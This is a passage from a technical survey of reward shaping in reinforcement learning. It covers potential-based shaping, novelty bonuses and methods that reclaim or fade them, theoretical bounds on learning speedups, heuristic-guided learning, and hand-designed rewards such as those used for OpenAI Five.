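If every Q-value starts at Q₀, the first update for an action raises its estimate only if R + F is larger than (1 − γ)Q₀. Shaping should put R + F above this threshold for steps towards the goal and below it for all other steps. Even a perfect potential can fail to do this. Müller and Kudenko used the optimal values as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid, and agents whose estimates started at 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. Agents whose estimates started at 0 progressed quickly but unsteadily, and starting at 0.01 removed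 the unsteadiness.

A neural network's starting values are hard to set, so Müller and Kudenko instead shift the potential by b/(γ − 1), which adds b to every reward except the last. Choosing b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r, where r is the usual reward per step, moves the threshold to zero. They applied the shift to deep reinforcement learning in two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car out of a valley, and found it made shaping more effective.

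Because the terminal potential has to stay at zero, the shift also rewards ending the episode. In a task with a reward of −1 per step, γ = 0.99 and Q₀ = 0, the shift lowers every nonterminal potential by 100. This cancels the penalty on ordinary steps but adds 100 to the reward for whichever step ends the episode, even if the agent has failed. The best policy is still the same, but early in training the agent may simply learn to end episodes.

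Adding a constant to all potentials cannot remove every misleading reward when the potentials vary smoothly. With γ = 0.95, a small improvement in potential from 0.75 to 0.78 gives a reward of 0.95 × 0.78 − 0.75 = −0.009. If the designer lowers all potentials by 1, the same improvement gives a positive reward, but so does a small step backwards from −0.25 to −0.26.

### Why novelty bonuses change the best policy

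A novelty bonus gives the agent extra reward for reaching states it has rarely seen or predicts badly. Unlike potential-based shaping, it usually subtracts nothing when the agent leaves those states, so the bonuses don't cancel out.

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, examined this problem in DoorKey, a small grid world in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal worth 1. They added a bonus of α/n, where n counts the agent's visits to its current position during the episode. With α = 0.025 and a discount factor γ of 0.995, waiting one step lowers the discounted goal reward by at most 0.005, but it counts as a second visit to the cell and adds a bonus of 0.0125. The best policy for the combined reward therefore wastes time. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, the same wait adds 0.0025 and lowers the goal reward by up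 to 0.01, so waiting near the goal reduces the total reward.

This bonus resets every episode, so training never uses it up. Bonuses that shrink over all of training can also fail. An agent rewarded for prediction errors may stop in front of a screen showing random images, because the next image never becomes predictable. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem.

### Taking the bonus back

Forbes and colleagues repair such bonuses by paying them and later reclaiming them. Their method, potential-based intrinsic motivation, leaves every bonus F_t unchanged until the last step of the episode, N − 1. It then replaces the last bonus with a deduction:

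−(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ)

Dividing each bonus by a power of γ offsets the discounting between that bonus and its deduction on the last step. In a three-step episode with γ = 0.95 and bonuses of 0.1 on the first two steps, the last step deducts 0.1/0.95² + 0.1/0.95 ≈ 0.216, so the discounted total of the bonuses and the deduction is zero.

If U_t is the discounted sum of the bonuses from step t onwards, then F_t = U_t − γU_{t+1}, which is the shaping formula with a potential of −U_t. The program never has to compute U_t, because this difference is the current bonus. After the deduction, what remains of the bonus at any step depends only on bonuses the agent has already received, so the agent's next action cannot affect it.

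The proof holds only if episodes end and bonuses don't depend on later actions. Most novelty bonuses meet the second condition. Empowerment bonuses, which reward states according to how much the agent's future actions can influence the world, generally do not.

A large deduction at the end of an episode can also temporarily teach the agent that the last part is bad, even though that is where the goal is. Forbes and colleagues reduce this problem by subtracting the average bonus from each bonus the agent receives, so that the expected final deduction is close to zero.

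Generalized reward matching lets the designer choose when to take back each bonus. A matching function gives the fraction of the bonus from step i to deduct at step t. The fractions for each bonus must add up to 1 by the end of the episode, and no part of a bonus may be deducted before the agent receives it. Forbes and colleagues proved that every potential-based reward that preserves the best policies fits this scheme. A simple version takes back each bonus after D steps, or at the end of the episode if that comes sooner. Setting D = 0 cancels each bonus immediately, while a large enough D makes the method equivalent to potential-based intrinsic motivation.

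Forbes and colleagues trained agents in DoorKey for 10 million steps with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. Episodes could last up to 640 steps. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, they obtained:

| Extra reward | Average bonus subtracted | Steps to converge (millions) | Average episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Did not converge | 635 |
| Plain novelty bonus | No | 6.07 | 62.0 |
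| Reclaimed at the end | No | Did not converge | 635 |
| Reclaimed at the end | Yes | 1.26 | 51.2 |
| Reclaimed after 10 steps | No | 1.18 | 37.6 |
| Reclaimed after 10 steps | Yes | 1.19 | 38.0 |
| Reclaimed after 1 step | No | 5.86 | 35.7 |
| Reclaimed after 1 step | Yes | 1.67 | 37.5 |

The plain bonus got the agent to the goal, but by a slow route, as expected from the calculation about waiting. Deducting the bonus after ten steps removed most of the delay and still helped exploration. A long wait before the deduction gives the agent time to follow the bonus before learning that it is worthless in the long run, but also lets errors in the agent's estimates build up. The results are sensitive to details. Without subtracting the average, the one-step version failed to converge at α = 0.02 but converged at the larger α of 0.025.

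### Correcting the bonus only where it misleads

Deducting bonuses at the end of an episode causes serious problems when episodes are long, because the deduction for an early bonus becomes very large. In DoorKey, dividing the earliest bonus by 0.995⁶³⁹ makes it about 25 times larger. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested the method on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which random play almost never scores. Episodes lasted up to 4,500 steps and the discount factor for the bonus was 0.99, so the multiplier could reach the order of 10¹⁹. The agent soon chose to stand still with a probability of almost 1 and never scored.

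Their alternative, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping or ADOPS, changes a bonus only when it would reverse the task's ranking of actions. The agent keeps separate value estimates for the task reward, Q_E and V_E, and for the bonus, V_I. At each step it compares the action's combined value with that of its current policy:

Q_E(s, a) + F + γV_I(s′) against V_E(s) + V_I(s)

If an action is worse than the current policy on the task reward alone, ADOPS lowers the bonus just enough to keep the action's combined value below the policy's. If the action is at least as good, ADOPS raises the bonus where necessary to keep its combined value at least as high as the policy's.

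For example, suppose V_E = 0.5 and V_I = 0.2, so the policy's combined value is 0.7, and an action has Q_E = 0.4. If the action's bonus and future bonuses add 0.35, its combined value is 0.75, which is above 0.7, so ADOPS cuts the bonus by slightly more than 0.05. If they add only 0.25, the combined value is 0.65 and ADOPS leaves the bonus unchanged.

This rule works without episodes and allows bonuses that depend on later actions. It also allows extra rewards that no potential can express, such as a bonus equal to the task reward. That bonus doubles every return, so the best policy stays the same, but its total depends on what the agent does. The proof assumes accurate value estimates and a training algorithm that never settles on a policy if changing one action in one state would give a policy it ranks strictly higher. The estimates are poor early in training, so Forbes and colleagues also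 tested ADOPES, a version that phases in the correction.

All the Montezuma's Revenge agents used PPO and random network distillation, which adds a novelty bonus equal to a network's error in predicting the output of a second, fixed network with random weights. Forbes and colleagues ran most methods 20 times, each version of generalized reward matching 10 times, and each version of potential-based intrinsic motivation once. They removed the usual cap on game rewards because the cap can change which policy is best.

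The paper reports the game scores as learning curves with significance tests. All three versions of ADOPS finished with higher scores than the plain novelty bonus, but the paper reports a significant advantage only for ADOPES (p = 0.038). Given the number of comparisons, this is modest evidence that correcting the bonus works better than leaving it unchanged. There is stronger evidence that reward matching does worse than the plain bonus in this game (p = 0.009 when the average bonus was subtracted and p = 0.031 otherwise).

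### Fading the bonus out

A simpler remedy is to reduce the extra reward to zero before training ends. Behboudian and colleagues proposed this method, called policy-invariant explicit shaping, after proving that an earlier way of turning arbitrary bonuses into potentials could change the best policy. They multiply the extra reward by a coefficient that starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount each episode. Some training schedules for language models similarly move from dense to sparse rewards.

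Once the coefficient reaches zero, the agent trains on the task reward alone, so the best policy is the correct one. This doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn that policy. In the corridor, the plain bonus starts at 0.25 for each forward step, and looping remains the best policy until the bonus falls below about 0.114. If the bonus fades at a constant rate, the agent trains under the wrong objective for the first 54% of the fade and must then unlearn the loop in the remaining training time.

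Removing a useful bonus too soon can also hurt performance. In the Montezuma's Revenge experiment, Forbes and colleagues faded the novelty bonus to zero by halfway through training. The agents did well at first, but their scores fell sharply as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. All three versions of ADOPS, which kept giving a bonus, outperformed fading (p < 0.0001 for each). The good early scores probably came from the smaller bonus rather than the fading, since an ADOPES agent that started with half the usual bonus also learned faster than the others.

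### Rewarding what the agent knows

Lidayan and colleagues argue that information keeps its value after an episode ends, which reclaiming a bonus at the end of each episode ignores. Their theory lets a potential reflect this lasting value. It starts from the Bayes-adaptive MDP, whose state includes the agent's physical situation and everything it has observed so far. The agent begins with probabilities for the tasks it might be facing and updates them as it acts. A learning algorithm is a policy in this MDP because it chooses actions based on the whole history.

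In an example from Lidayan and colleagues, a caterpillar can eat from a weed that is certain to feed it or spend energy checking a nearby bush, which has better food 10% of the time. Checking can be worthwhile even though the bush is usually empty, because the caterpillar can return to the weed and will never need to check again. Lidayan and colleagues split the value of any state into the value of the agent's physical position, judged by its initial beliefs, and the value of the information it has gathered. A bonus for being near a goal signals the value of the position, and a novelty bonus signals the value of the information. The noisy TV is a bad signal of value because its surprises don't help the agent earn more reward.

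The corresponding extra reward uses a potential φ that depends on the history h:

F = γφ(h_t) − φ(h_{t−1})

Lidayan and colleagues proved that this is the only form that preserves the best learning algorithm in every meta-learning problem. In meta-learning, an outer program searches for algorithms that learn well across many tasks. They tested the result on two slot machines that pay with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, in random order, with ten pulls per task. A potential equal to the number of pulls on the first machine that paid helped the outer program find a good strategy sooner. Adding that number directly to the reward as a bonus produced agents that kept pulling that machine even when it was the worse one.

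An agent learning a single task needs a further condition, because its history continues across episodes and cannot be reset at the end of each one. If the potential is bounded and never falls during training, its total remaining increase eventually drops below any chosen ε. After that, no policy can gain more than ε from the bonus, so the best policy for the combined reward is within ε of optimal for the task. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes.

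One example of such a potential comes from a task with 100 levers. One lever pays 10 per pull, γ is 0.9, and the potential is the number of different levers tried. After k levers, repeating an old one earns a shaping reward of −0.1k and trying a new one earns 0.9 − 0.1k, so a new lever earns 0.9 more, but only the first time it is pulled. Once the agent has tried them all, every pull earns a shaping reward of −10, so the shaping reward no longer affects its choice. In 32 runs, Lidayan and colleagues found that this potential made deep Q-learning agents try more levers on average and still settle on the paying one. When the agents instead got a bonus for varied recent choices, they kept switching away from the paying lever.

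They also trained PPO on the car in the valley, which must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. A direct bonus for distance from the bottom taught the agent to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. Using the current distance as a potential removed that incentive but didn't speed up learning, possibly because the car lost the bonus it had gained whenever it rolled downhill. The agents learned to reach the goal sooner when the potential was a smoothed record of the greatest distance reached so far. This record never falls, so rolling back brought no extra penalty.

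## How much reward shaping can speed up learning

Shaping rewards with a potential function can leave the best policy unchanged without saving any training time. Bahrpeyma found only partial theories of when shaping helps, each for a particular kind of learner. Together, these theories explain why some extra rewards cut training time by a factor of a thousand while others increase it.

### A penalty for every step

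One of the largest speedups requires no knowledge of the task. Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that a Q-learning agent without prior information can find a goal in a polynomial number of steps if the designer penalizes the agent for each action or changes its initial Q-values. Earlier analyses had concluded that without these changes the agent could need exponentially many steps, even if every action had a predictable effect.

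The penalty works like optimistic initial values. When an action fails, its value drops below those of the untried actions, so an agent that always picks the highest value tries those next. If the agent keeps revisiting a region, the values there fall until it leaves.

Koenig and Simmons's *Exploration with and without a Map* gives a limit on the order of n³ steps for tasks with n states and predictable actions. No method that starts without knowing what its actions do can improve on this order in every task. The paper's worst case is a chain in which each state has one action leading forward and one leading back to each earlier state. With 100 states, an unlucky agent needs at least 166,650 steps. Remembering a map of explored states helps in some other tasks. In one with 101 states, Q-learning can need 62,475 steps, while an agent with a map needs at most 3,974.

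With the same penalty, an agent can open the ten-position lock within 395 steps, while random search without the penalty takes 1,398,100 steps on average. The bound holds for an agent with γ = 1, a step size of 1 and a table of zeros that always picks the action with the highest value. It comes from tracking the sum of all the table's entries minus the best value in the agent's current position. This quantity starts at 0 and falls by 1 on every step, except for at most ten steps that keep the agent in the first position. No entry can fall below minus the number of steps needed to open the lock when starting with that choice. That number is 11 for each of the 30 wrong choices and totals 55 for the ten right ones, so the quantity cannot fall below −385, and the lock must open within 395 steps.

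With γ = 0.95, a constant potential of 20 supplies the same penalty for each step that doesn't open the lock.

But the limit still grows with the number of states. For a task with a million states, n³ is 10¹⁸, so an agent has to avoid exploring most of those states.

### The reward horizon

*The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003) measures a task's difficulty by how far ahead an agent must look to choose well. A task has a reward horizon of H if the agent can find the best first action by comparing returns over the next H steps, using a reasonable number of samples. This has to hold only in the critical region, the states that the best policy visits.

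Their algorithm starts from the initial state and tries every possible H-step policy many times. It then fixes the first action of the policy with the highest average return and moves on to the states that this action leads to. It stops when many episodes in a row have passed only through states with fixed actions. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, limits the number of visits needed to fix one state's action to

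K × (32 H² r² / ε²) × ln(K/δ), where K = bᴴ⁻¹ |A|ᴴ

Here |A| is the number of actions, b is the largest number of states an action can lead to, and K is the number of H-step policies. The largest reward is r, ε is the acceptable error, and δ is the acceptable chance of failure.

The total learning time is polynomial in the size of the critical region and doesn't depend on the size of the whole task, but it is exponential in H. In the lock, a horizon of 10 gives 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 policies to compare, while a horizon of 1 gives four. The total also grows as 1/p, where p is the probability of reaching the least likely state the agent has to learn, so a rarely visited but important state can still make learning slow.

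Shaping can shorten the horizon H. If the potential equals the optimal value of each state, the shaped reward for a single step is enough to identify the best action, so H = 1.

Laud and DeJong tested the idea on a simulated two-legged walker that took about 30 actions per episode and learned by ordinary Q-learning. They used one shaping reward throughout and varied how often the agent received it. When it came less often, the agent got the average over the interval. The table gives the number of episodes before the walker first averaged 11 metres:

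| Shaping reward | Episodes |
|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
| After every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| After every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| Never | 7,000 |

Laud ran a similar test on a 100-by-100 grid where the agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite one, at least 198 moves away. Each move went in a random direction 20% of the time. The potential rose in bands, so the agent had to take H steps before it received useful feedback. Q-learning converged after about 800,000 actions when H was 12 and about 3.5 million when H was 34. When H was 198, the agent learned at almost the same speed as without shaping.

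Learning time in this grid grew roughly as H to the power of 1.4 between those two horizons, which is far slower than exponential growth. The exponential bound comes from testing each policy separately, whereas Q-learning reuses what it learns about a state for every route through that state. A grid also has only 2H² + 2H + 1 cells within H moves of the start.

### Limiting where the agent explores

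Laud and DeJong's algorithm needs to know H. In 2022, Gupta, Pacchiano and colleagues, in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, instead gave the agent a rough estimate Ṽ(s) of the optimal value V*(s), with a known limit on its error:

Ṽ(s) ≤ V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

The factor β measures how accurate the estimate Ṽ is. If β is 1, Ṽ is exact, and if β is 1.5, the true value may be up to 50% higher than Ṽ.

They built on UCBVI, an algorithm that learns a model of the task and plans with it, adding a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. Ordinarily, the bonus is about H/√N, where N counts how often the agent has tried the action and H is now the length of an episode. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so H is also the largest possible return. Gupta and colleagues changed the algorithm in two places:

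- They scaled the bonus by β times the typical size of Ṽ in the next state, instead of H. States that can't be worth much then attract less exploration.
- They clipped the agent's estimated value of each state at βṼ(s). An action that leads to a state with a low ceiling soon looks worse than the best action, and the agent stops taking it.

For example, suppose the best value in a state is 1, and a wrong action gives no immediate reward and leads to a state with Ṽ = 0.5. If β is 1.5, the ceiling is 0.75, so the action is worse than the best one by at least Δ = 0.25. Up to constants and logarithms, ruling it out takes about β²Ṽmax²/Δ² visits, where Ṽmax is the largest value of Ṽ. If Ṽmax = 1, this gives 36 visits for β = 1.5 and 9 for β = 1.2, where Δ is 0.4. With β = 2, the ceiling is 1, so clipping cannot rule the action out.

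Once the agent has ruled out such actions, it no longer visits any state that it can reach only through them. Gupta and colleagues measured the effect by the regret, the total return lost over T episodes compared with the best policy. Leaving out logarithms, the main term of their bound changes as follows:

| | Main term of the regret bound |
|---|---|
| UCBVI | H² × √(states × actions × T) |
| With Ṽ | H × βṼmax × √(remaining states × actions × T) |

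A further term covers the cost of ruling actions out and grows only logarithmically with T.

If an episode has 100 steps and its total reward never exceeds 1, H² is 10,000, while H × βṼmax is at most 150 with β = 1.5. Most of that reduction requires little knowledge of the task, since a designer who knew only that no return exceeds 1 could set the ceiling to 1 everywhere and get 100. Information about individual states matters mainly because it reduces the number of remaining states.

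The experiments fit this explanation. Gupta and colleagues used three mazes and made Ṽ by multiplying the true values by random factors. The version with both changes generally had the lowest regret, followed by clipping alone. The gain was large in a corridor where the agent started in the middle and could ignore everything on one side, and smaller in a corridor with only one way to go. Estimates with β = 1.2 and β = 1.5 worked about equally well, but very large values of β slowed learning, especially in corridors, where a bad estimate on the only route to the goal is hard to avoid. The agent could also learn which β to use from its returns, with little loss unless β was large.

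Ṽ changes the bonus and the value estimates but adds no F to the reward, so this is not strictly reward shaping. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) adds potential-based rewards to a version of Q-learning that also uses the potential for its bonus and clipping. It proves that learning becomes more efficient if the potential is always between the optimal value and H. The potential can be learned from records of earlier behaviour, even if that behaviour depended on information missing from the records. *Learning Upper Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL* (2025) also addresses Gupta and colleagues' assumption that someone supplies an accurate Ṽ, by learning upper and lower limits on the values.

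### Shortening the agent's horizon

An agent with a perfect potential could choose well by looking one step ahead, but it doesn't know that. It keeps its old discount factor and still tries to work out the distant consequences of every action. In 2021, Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, therefore changed the discount together with the reward. Their method takes a heuristic h(s), which is a guess at the optimal value, and a mixing coefficient λ between 0 and 1:

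new reward = r + (1 − λ) γ h(s′)

new discount = λγ

The agent faces the original task when λ = 1 and considers only the next reward and the heuristic value of the next state when λ = 0. In the corridor with γ = 0.95, let h(s) = s/4 in cells 0 to 3 and 0 at the goal. With λ = 0, an agent in cell 2 compares 0.7125 for moving right with 0.2375 for moving left. It chooses correctly in every cell without any long-term learning.

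A wrong heuristic can mislead the agent just as quickly. If h falls from 1 in cell 0 to 0.25 in cell 3, the agent in cell 0 prefers to stay there forever unless λ exceeds about 0.86. Cheng and colleagues therefore raise λ during training, so that the agent relies on the heuristic early on and on its own experience later.

They split the return that a policy π loses in the original task into two parts, regret and bias. Let W*(s) be the optimal value in the mixed task and W(s) the value of π there. Then

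regret = λ × [W* − W at the start] + (1 − λ)/(1 − γ) × [average of W* − W over the states π visits]

bias = [V* − W* at the start] + γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γ) × [average of h − W* over the next states π reaches]

The regret measures how well the agent has solved the mixed task, which is easier when λ is small. The bias measures the cost of solving the wrong task, which disappears at λ = 1. If h is within ε of the optimal values, apart from a constant, the bias is at most ε(1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)². For γ = 0.95 this gives:

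| λ | New discount | Effective horizon in steps | Largest bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 400ε |
| 0.5 | 0.475 | 1.9 | 110ε |
| 0.9 | 0.855 | 6.9 | 8.4ε |

With rewards between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 20, so the bound for λ = 0 is informative only if ε is below 0.05.

A heuristic can be far less accurate than that and still work, because it mainly needs to rise in the right direction. In a ten-state chain, Cheng and colleagues used the values of a policy that moved at random as the heuristic, and the agent found the best policy when λ was 0.5 or less. The values of a short-sighted policy made a worse heuristic because they pointed the agent the wrong way, even though that policy earned more reward from the starting state than the random one.

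Cheng and colleagues also showed that cautious heuristics keep the bias small. It helps if h(s) never exceeds the best available r + γh(s′), because the agent then isn't misled by inflated values. Gupta and colleagues' ceiling, however, must lie above the true value, or it could rule out the best action. So whether a designer should guess high or low depends on how the agent uses the guess.

The experiments used soft actor-critic, a common algorithm for continuous control, to train simulated robots, and each test was repeated 30 times. In a task where an arm had to reach a target, the heuristic was based on the arm's distance from it. In four other tasks, the heuristic was fitted to returns from earlier policies. The method learned faster overall, although the gain was minor for a running robot called HalfCheetah, and a swimming robot may have settled on a worse solution.

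Potential-based shaping with the same heuristics did worse than no shaping. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the shaping changing the scale of the rewards, to which soft actor-critic is sensitive, and leaving the horizon long. A test on a hopping robot supports the second reason, because the method worked best with λ near 0.95 and performance dropped when λ rose above 0.98.

### Potentials from a simplified copy of the task

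A designer who cannot guess values directly can define and solve a simpler version of the task. Canonaco and colleagues, developing an idea from Cipollone and colleagues, group the states into a much smaller set, compute the optimal value of each group, and use it as the potential of every state in the group. For a building with eight rooms, their simplified task contained only the rooms and the connections between them. Q-learning learned faster with the resulting potential than without it.

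Such a potential is constant inside a room, so the guidance comes at the doors. If one room has a potential of 0.8 and the next has 0.9, then with γ = 0.95 the agent receives a shaping reward of −0.04 for each step inside the first room and 0.055 for the step through the door. In Laud and DeJong's terms, this reduces the reward horizon from the length of the building to roughly the size of a room.

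Canonaco and colleagues also proved a result for value iteration, a planning method that applies the Bellman equation repeatedly to a known model. Each round multiplies the largest possible error by γ. If the potential halves the initial error, planning needs about 14 fewer rounds at γ = 0.95, whatever the target accuracy. Without shaping, reducing an error of 1 to 0.01 takes 90 rounds, so the improvement is modest. Shaping helps much more in the lock because it reduces exploration to find the reward, which a planner doesn't need.

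On three Atari games (Freeway, Q*Bert and Venture), a simple fully connected network with shaping performed about as well as the convolutional networks, designed for images, that usually play these games.

### Good and bad potentials in the lock

The lock can show how much a potential's direction affects learning speed. The agent in this example has γ = 0.95, a step size of 1 and a value table that starts at zero. It always picks the action with the highest value and breaks ties at random.

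One correct potential sets Φ to n/10 in position n and to 0 once the lock is open. A right choice in position 1 earns 0.09, and later right choices earn slightly less. A wrong choice in position n earns 0.095 − n/10, which is always negative. Even after adding the value of starting again, a wrong choice looks worse than an untried one, so the agent never repeats it.

A misleading potential is Φ = (1 − n)/10, which falls from 0 in position 1 to −0.9 in position 10. The first right choice now gives a reward of −0.095, while a wrong choice in position 1 gives 0. The agent opens the lock only if it follows its first right choice with nine more in a row. If a mistake sends it back to position 1, it never chooses to leave that position again.

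| Extra reward | Steps to open the lock |
|---|---|
| None | 1,398,100 on average |
| −1 per step, with γ = 1 | At most 395 |
| Correct potential | 92.5 on average, at most 175 |
| Misleading potential | Never, except with probability 1 in 262,144 |

Occasional random actions would eventually free the agent from the misleading potential. Adding 2 to the potential of every position would too, because all potentials would then lie above the true values, even though the ranking would still be backwards. While the agent loops, the values it has overestimated shrink towards zero, but the value of the right choice in position 1 cannot fall below its true level of 0.63, so the agent must eventually make that choice. The proofs for exploration with high ceilings or high initial values rely on the same mechanism.

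Automatically generated potentials can also mislead the agent. *RECREG* (2026), a paper on learning under safety rules, tested shaping rewards derived from a reward machine, a small diagram of the stages of a task. In one gridworld, these rewards made learning slightly unstable, and the agent settled on a suboptimal policy. With a different shaping reward, based on cycles, the agent reached the best policy. With another learning algorithm, the automatic rewards destabilised training completely and left the agent with the safest policy, which earned no reward.

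### What partial knowledge is worth

If the best potential is the optimal value function, a potential good enough to speed up learning much might already contain most of the solution. Gupta and colleagues don't answer this objection with their experiments, because they made their value estimates by distorting the true values.

The correct potential for the lock depends only on the position number, so a designer who knows what counts as progress can write it without knowing which of the 4¹⁰ possible combinations is right.

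Even one intermediate goal helps a great deal. Suppose the designer adds a single reward for reaching the halfway point, after five right choices. Random search reaches that point after an average of 1,364 steps. An idealised agent that can then repeat the first half without error needs another 6,479 steps to find the rest, including the steps back to the halfway point after each mistake. The total is 7,843 steps, about 1/178 of the number needed without the added reward.

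Laud tested such shortcuts with incomplete or wrong knowledge. In one version of the large grid, only diagonals spaced up to ten steps apart had their correct values, and all other cells had a fixed low potential. In another, Laud marked cells along two walls and gave them rough values based on their distance from the start. Shaping sped up Q-learning in both versions, though less so when the marked cells were farther apart. The low potential of the cells between them also penalised good moves that ended there, and Q-learning needed extra experience to correct this.

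The vaguest advice Laud gave the agent was only that moving up or right was good, and an automatic procedure adjusted the potential during training. Q-learning converged after about 800,000 actions, as fast as with a hand-built potential that gave accurate feedback every 12 steps. With advice about only one of the two directions, it took about 3.5 million actions.

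## How shaping rewards are built, with results in games and robotics

Laud's advice to move up or right sped up learning in a grid, but most tasks need more detailed guidance. A designer can write this guidance by hand, derive it from a formal description of the task, learn it from demonstrations or search for it with an algorithm.

### Hand-written subgoals and distances

To write a shaping reward by hand, a designer picks measurable signs of progress, such as a gripper's distance from a cup or how far a drawer is open, and gives each a weight. A program then computes the weighted sum from the simulator's state at every step.

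If a wall stands between a robot and its goal, a reward for closeness penalises the robot for moving away from the goal to get around the wall. When a reward combines several aims, their weights are also hard to balance. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a humanoid robot that has to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. Too much weight on any one of these aims destabilises the behaviour, and with a human-designed reward the robot reached the package but did not complete the delivery.

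On long tasks, a single reward may guide the agent only through the first stage. In *GORDON*, Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot arms on four multi-stage tasks, such as opening a box and putting two shoes in it. With one hand-written reward for the whole task, the agents opened the box in 96% of test episodes but never put a shoe in it. With a separate hand-written reward and a separate policy for each stage, they completed the task in 69% of episodes.

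### OpenAI Five: a game of 20,000 decisions

OpenAI Five combined a hand-written reward with a restricted action set to play Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. In 2019 it became the first AI system to defeat the world champions at an esports game. A Dota 2 game lasts about 45 minutes at 30 frames per second, and the agent chose an action on every fourth frame, so each episode had about 20,000 decisions, compared with the usual 80 moves in a chess game and 150 in a Go game.

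Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the agent with PPO for ten months, mostly on games against itself. They wrote the reward at the start of the project from their own knowledge of the game and later made only minor changes. Its main parts were:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
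| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero |
| Gaining one point of experience | 0.002 | The hero |
| Regaining health, from none to full | 2 | The hero |
| Dying | −1 | The hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero |
| Each second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | The hero |

The negative reward for a kill corrects for double counting. A kill also brings gold and experience, which already earn a high reward.

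With these weights, a hero earns as much from 833 units of gold at the start of a game as from winning it. Heroes become much stronger and collect more of everything as a game goes on, so Berner and colleagues multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. After 45 minutes a barracks is worth 0.6, while a win is still worth 5. They also subtracted the average reward of the opposing team, so that one team's gain was always the other's loss. Early in training each hero kept most of its own reward, so it was clearer whose actions had earned it. Later the heroes shared their rewards more evenly.

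The reward loosely follows potential-based shaping, but the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged doesn't apply. A hero is rewarded for gaining gold but not penalized for losing it, so gold that it loses and regains counts twice.

In a smaller experiment, Berner and colleagues rewarded an agent only for the result of the game. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating on which random play scores 0, a simple scripted program about 100, and the version that beat the champions 254. To their surprise, the agent reached 155, but it needed far more training than the agent with the shaped reward. It played the opening less effectively and learned to coordinate fights late in the game.

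The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the partial rewards, because the horizon also changed, from 180 seconds to one hour. A win 45 minutes away keeps 47% of its value with the one-hour horizon but only about 3 × 10⁻⁷ of it with the 180-second horizon, which would have left an agent rewarded only for winning with almost no basis for choosing between opening moves.

The full action set had 1,837,080 combinations, each combining one of up to 30 basic commands with a delay, a target unit and a position. Hand-written filters removed commands that could not work at that moment, such as a spell that was still recharging or an attack with no valid target nearby. In the games against the champions, this left an average of 8.1 basic commands per step. Depending on the hero, the agent still had 8,000 to 80,000 complete actions to choose from.

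Scripts, rather than the agent, chose which abilities to improve, which items to buy and which to keep ready for use, and they controlled the courier that delivers items. Berner and colleagues also excluded items that let a player control several units at once. They believed that the agent could eventually have played better without the scripts, but it was already superhuman with them. Giving the agent a new action was also risky, because it might quickly learn never to use the action and so miss the few situations where it helped. To keep the agent from depending on one fixed script, they randomly varied the purchases and ability choices during training.

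### Deriving rewards from a description of the task

Designers often know the stages of a task even when they can't say how valuable each state is. A reward machine represents these stages as nodes in a small state machine. It moves from one node to another when a specified event occurs, and gives rewards based on progress through the stages. For a key-and-door task, the events might be "has key", "door open" and "at goal". The agent observes the current node along with the ordinary state, because the value of being at the door depends on whether the agent has the key.

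The values of the nodes can also serve as a potential. Suppose each arrow counts as one step with a discount of 0.9, and the last arrow gives a reward of 1. The Bellman equation then gives the three stages values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. If the agent uses γ = 0.99, picking up the key adds a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.081, while each step without progress in the first stage subtracts 0.0081. This potential, like one that is constant inside a room, gives the agent no direction toward the key. The designer also has to supply a program that detects the events reliably.

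State machines become large when subtasks can happen in any order. Ten independent subtasks have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of finished and unfinished, and each combination needs its own node. Schmeil, Waxenegger-Wilfing and Schirmer (2026), in *A Reward-Petri-Net Interpretation of Temporal Behavior Trees*, avoid this with Petri nets, which track each subtask with its own token. The designer writes the task as a tree of sequences, alternatives and parallel subtasks. Each leaf is a condition over time, such as "hold the key until facing the door". A program translates the tree into a Petri net and divides the total reward among its parts.

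They tested this on five increasingly difficult grid worlds with keys, locked doors and obstacles, averaging results over five PPO runs. One agent received only the usual sparse reward. Another also observed its progress through the tree but got a reward only at the end, and two more received rewards for completed parts. Observing progress alone made some of the harder tasks learnable, although results varied a lot between runs. Spreading the reward over the parts improved learning further. Shaping therefore accounts for only some of the gain over the first agent, and the rest comes from a better description of the agent's state.

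The tree can also reward the wrong behavior. In the mazes, the agent earned a reward for each locked door it opened until it found the goal, so opening an unnecessary door could increase its total reward unless the penalty for the extra steps was larger. After a failure, the program resets that part of the task and lets the agent try again, so a run that broke a rule can still count as complete. In the experiments, the penalty for a failure was only 1% of the reward for the corresponding success.

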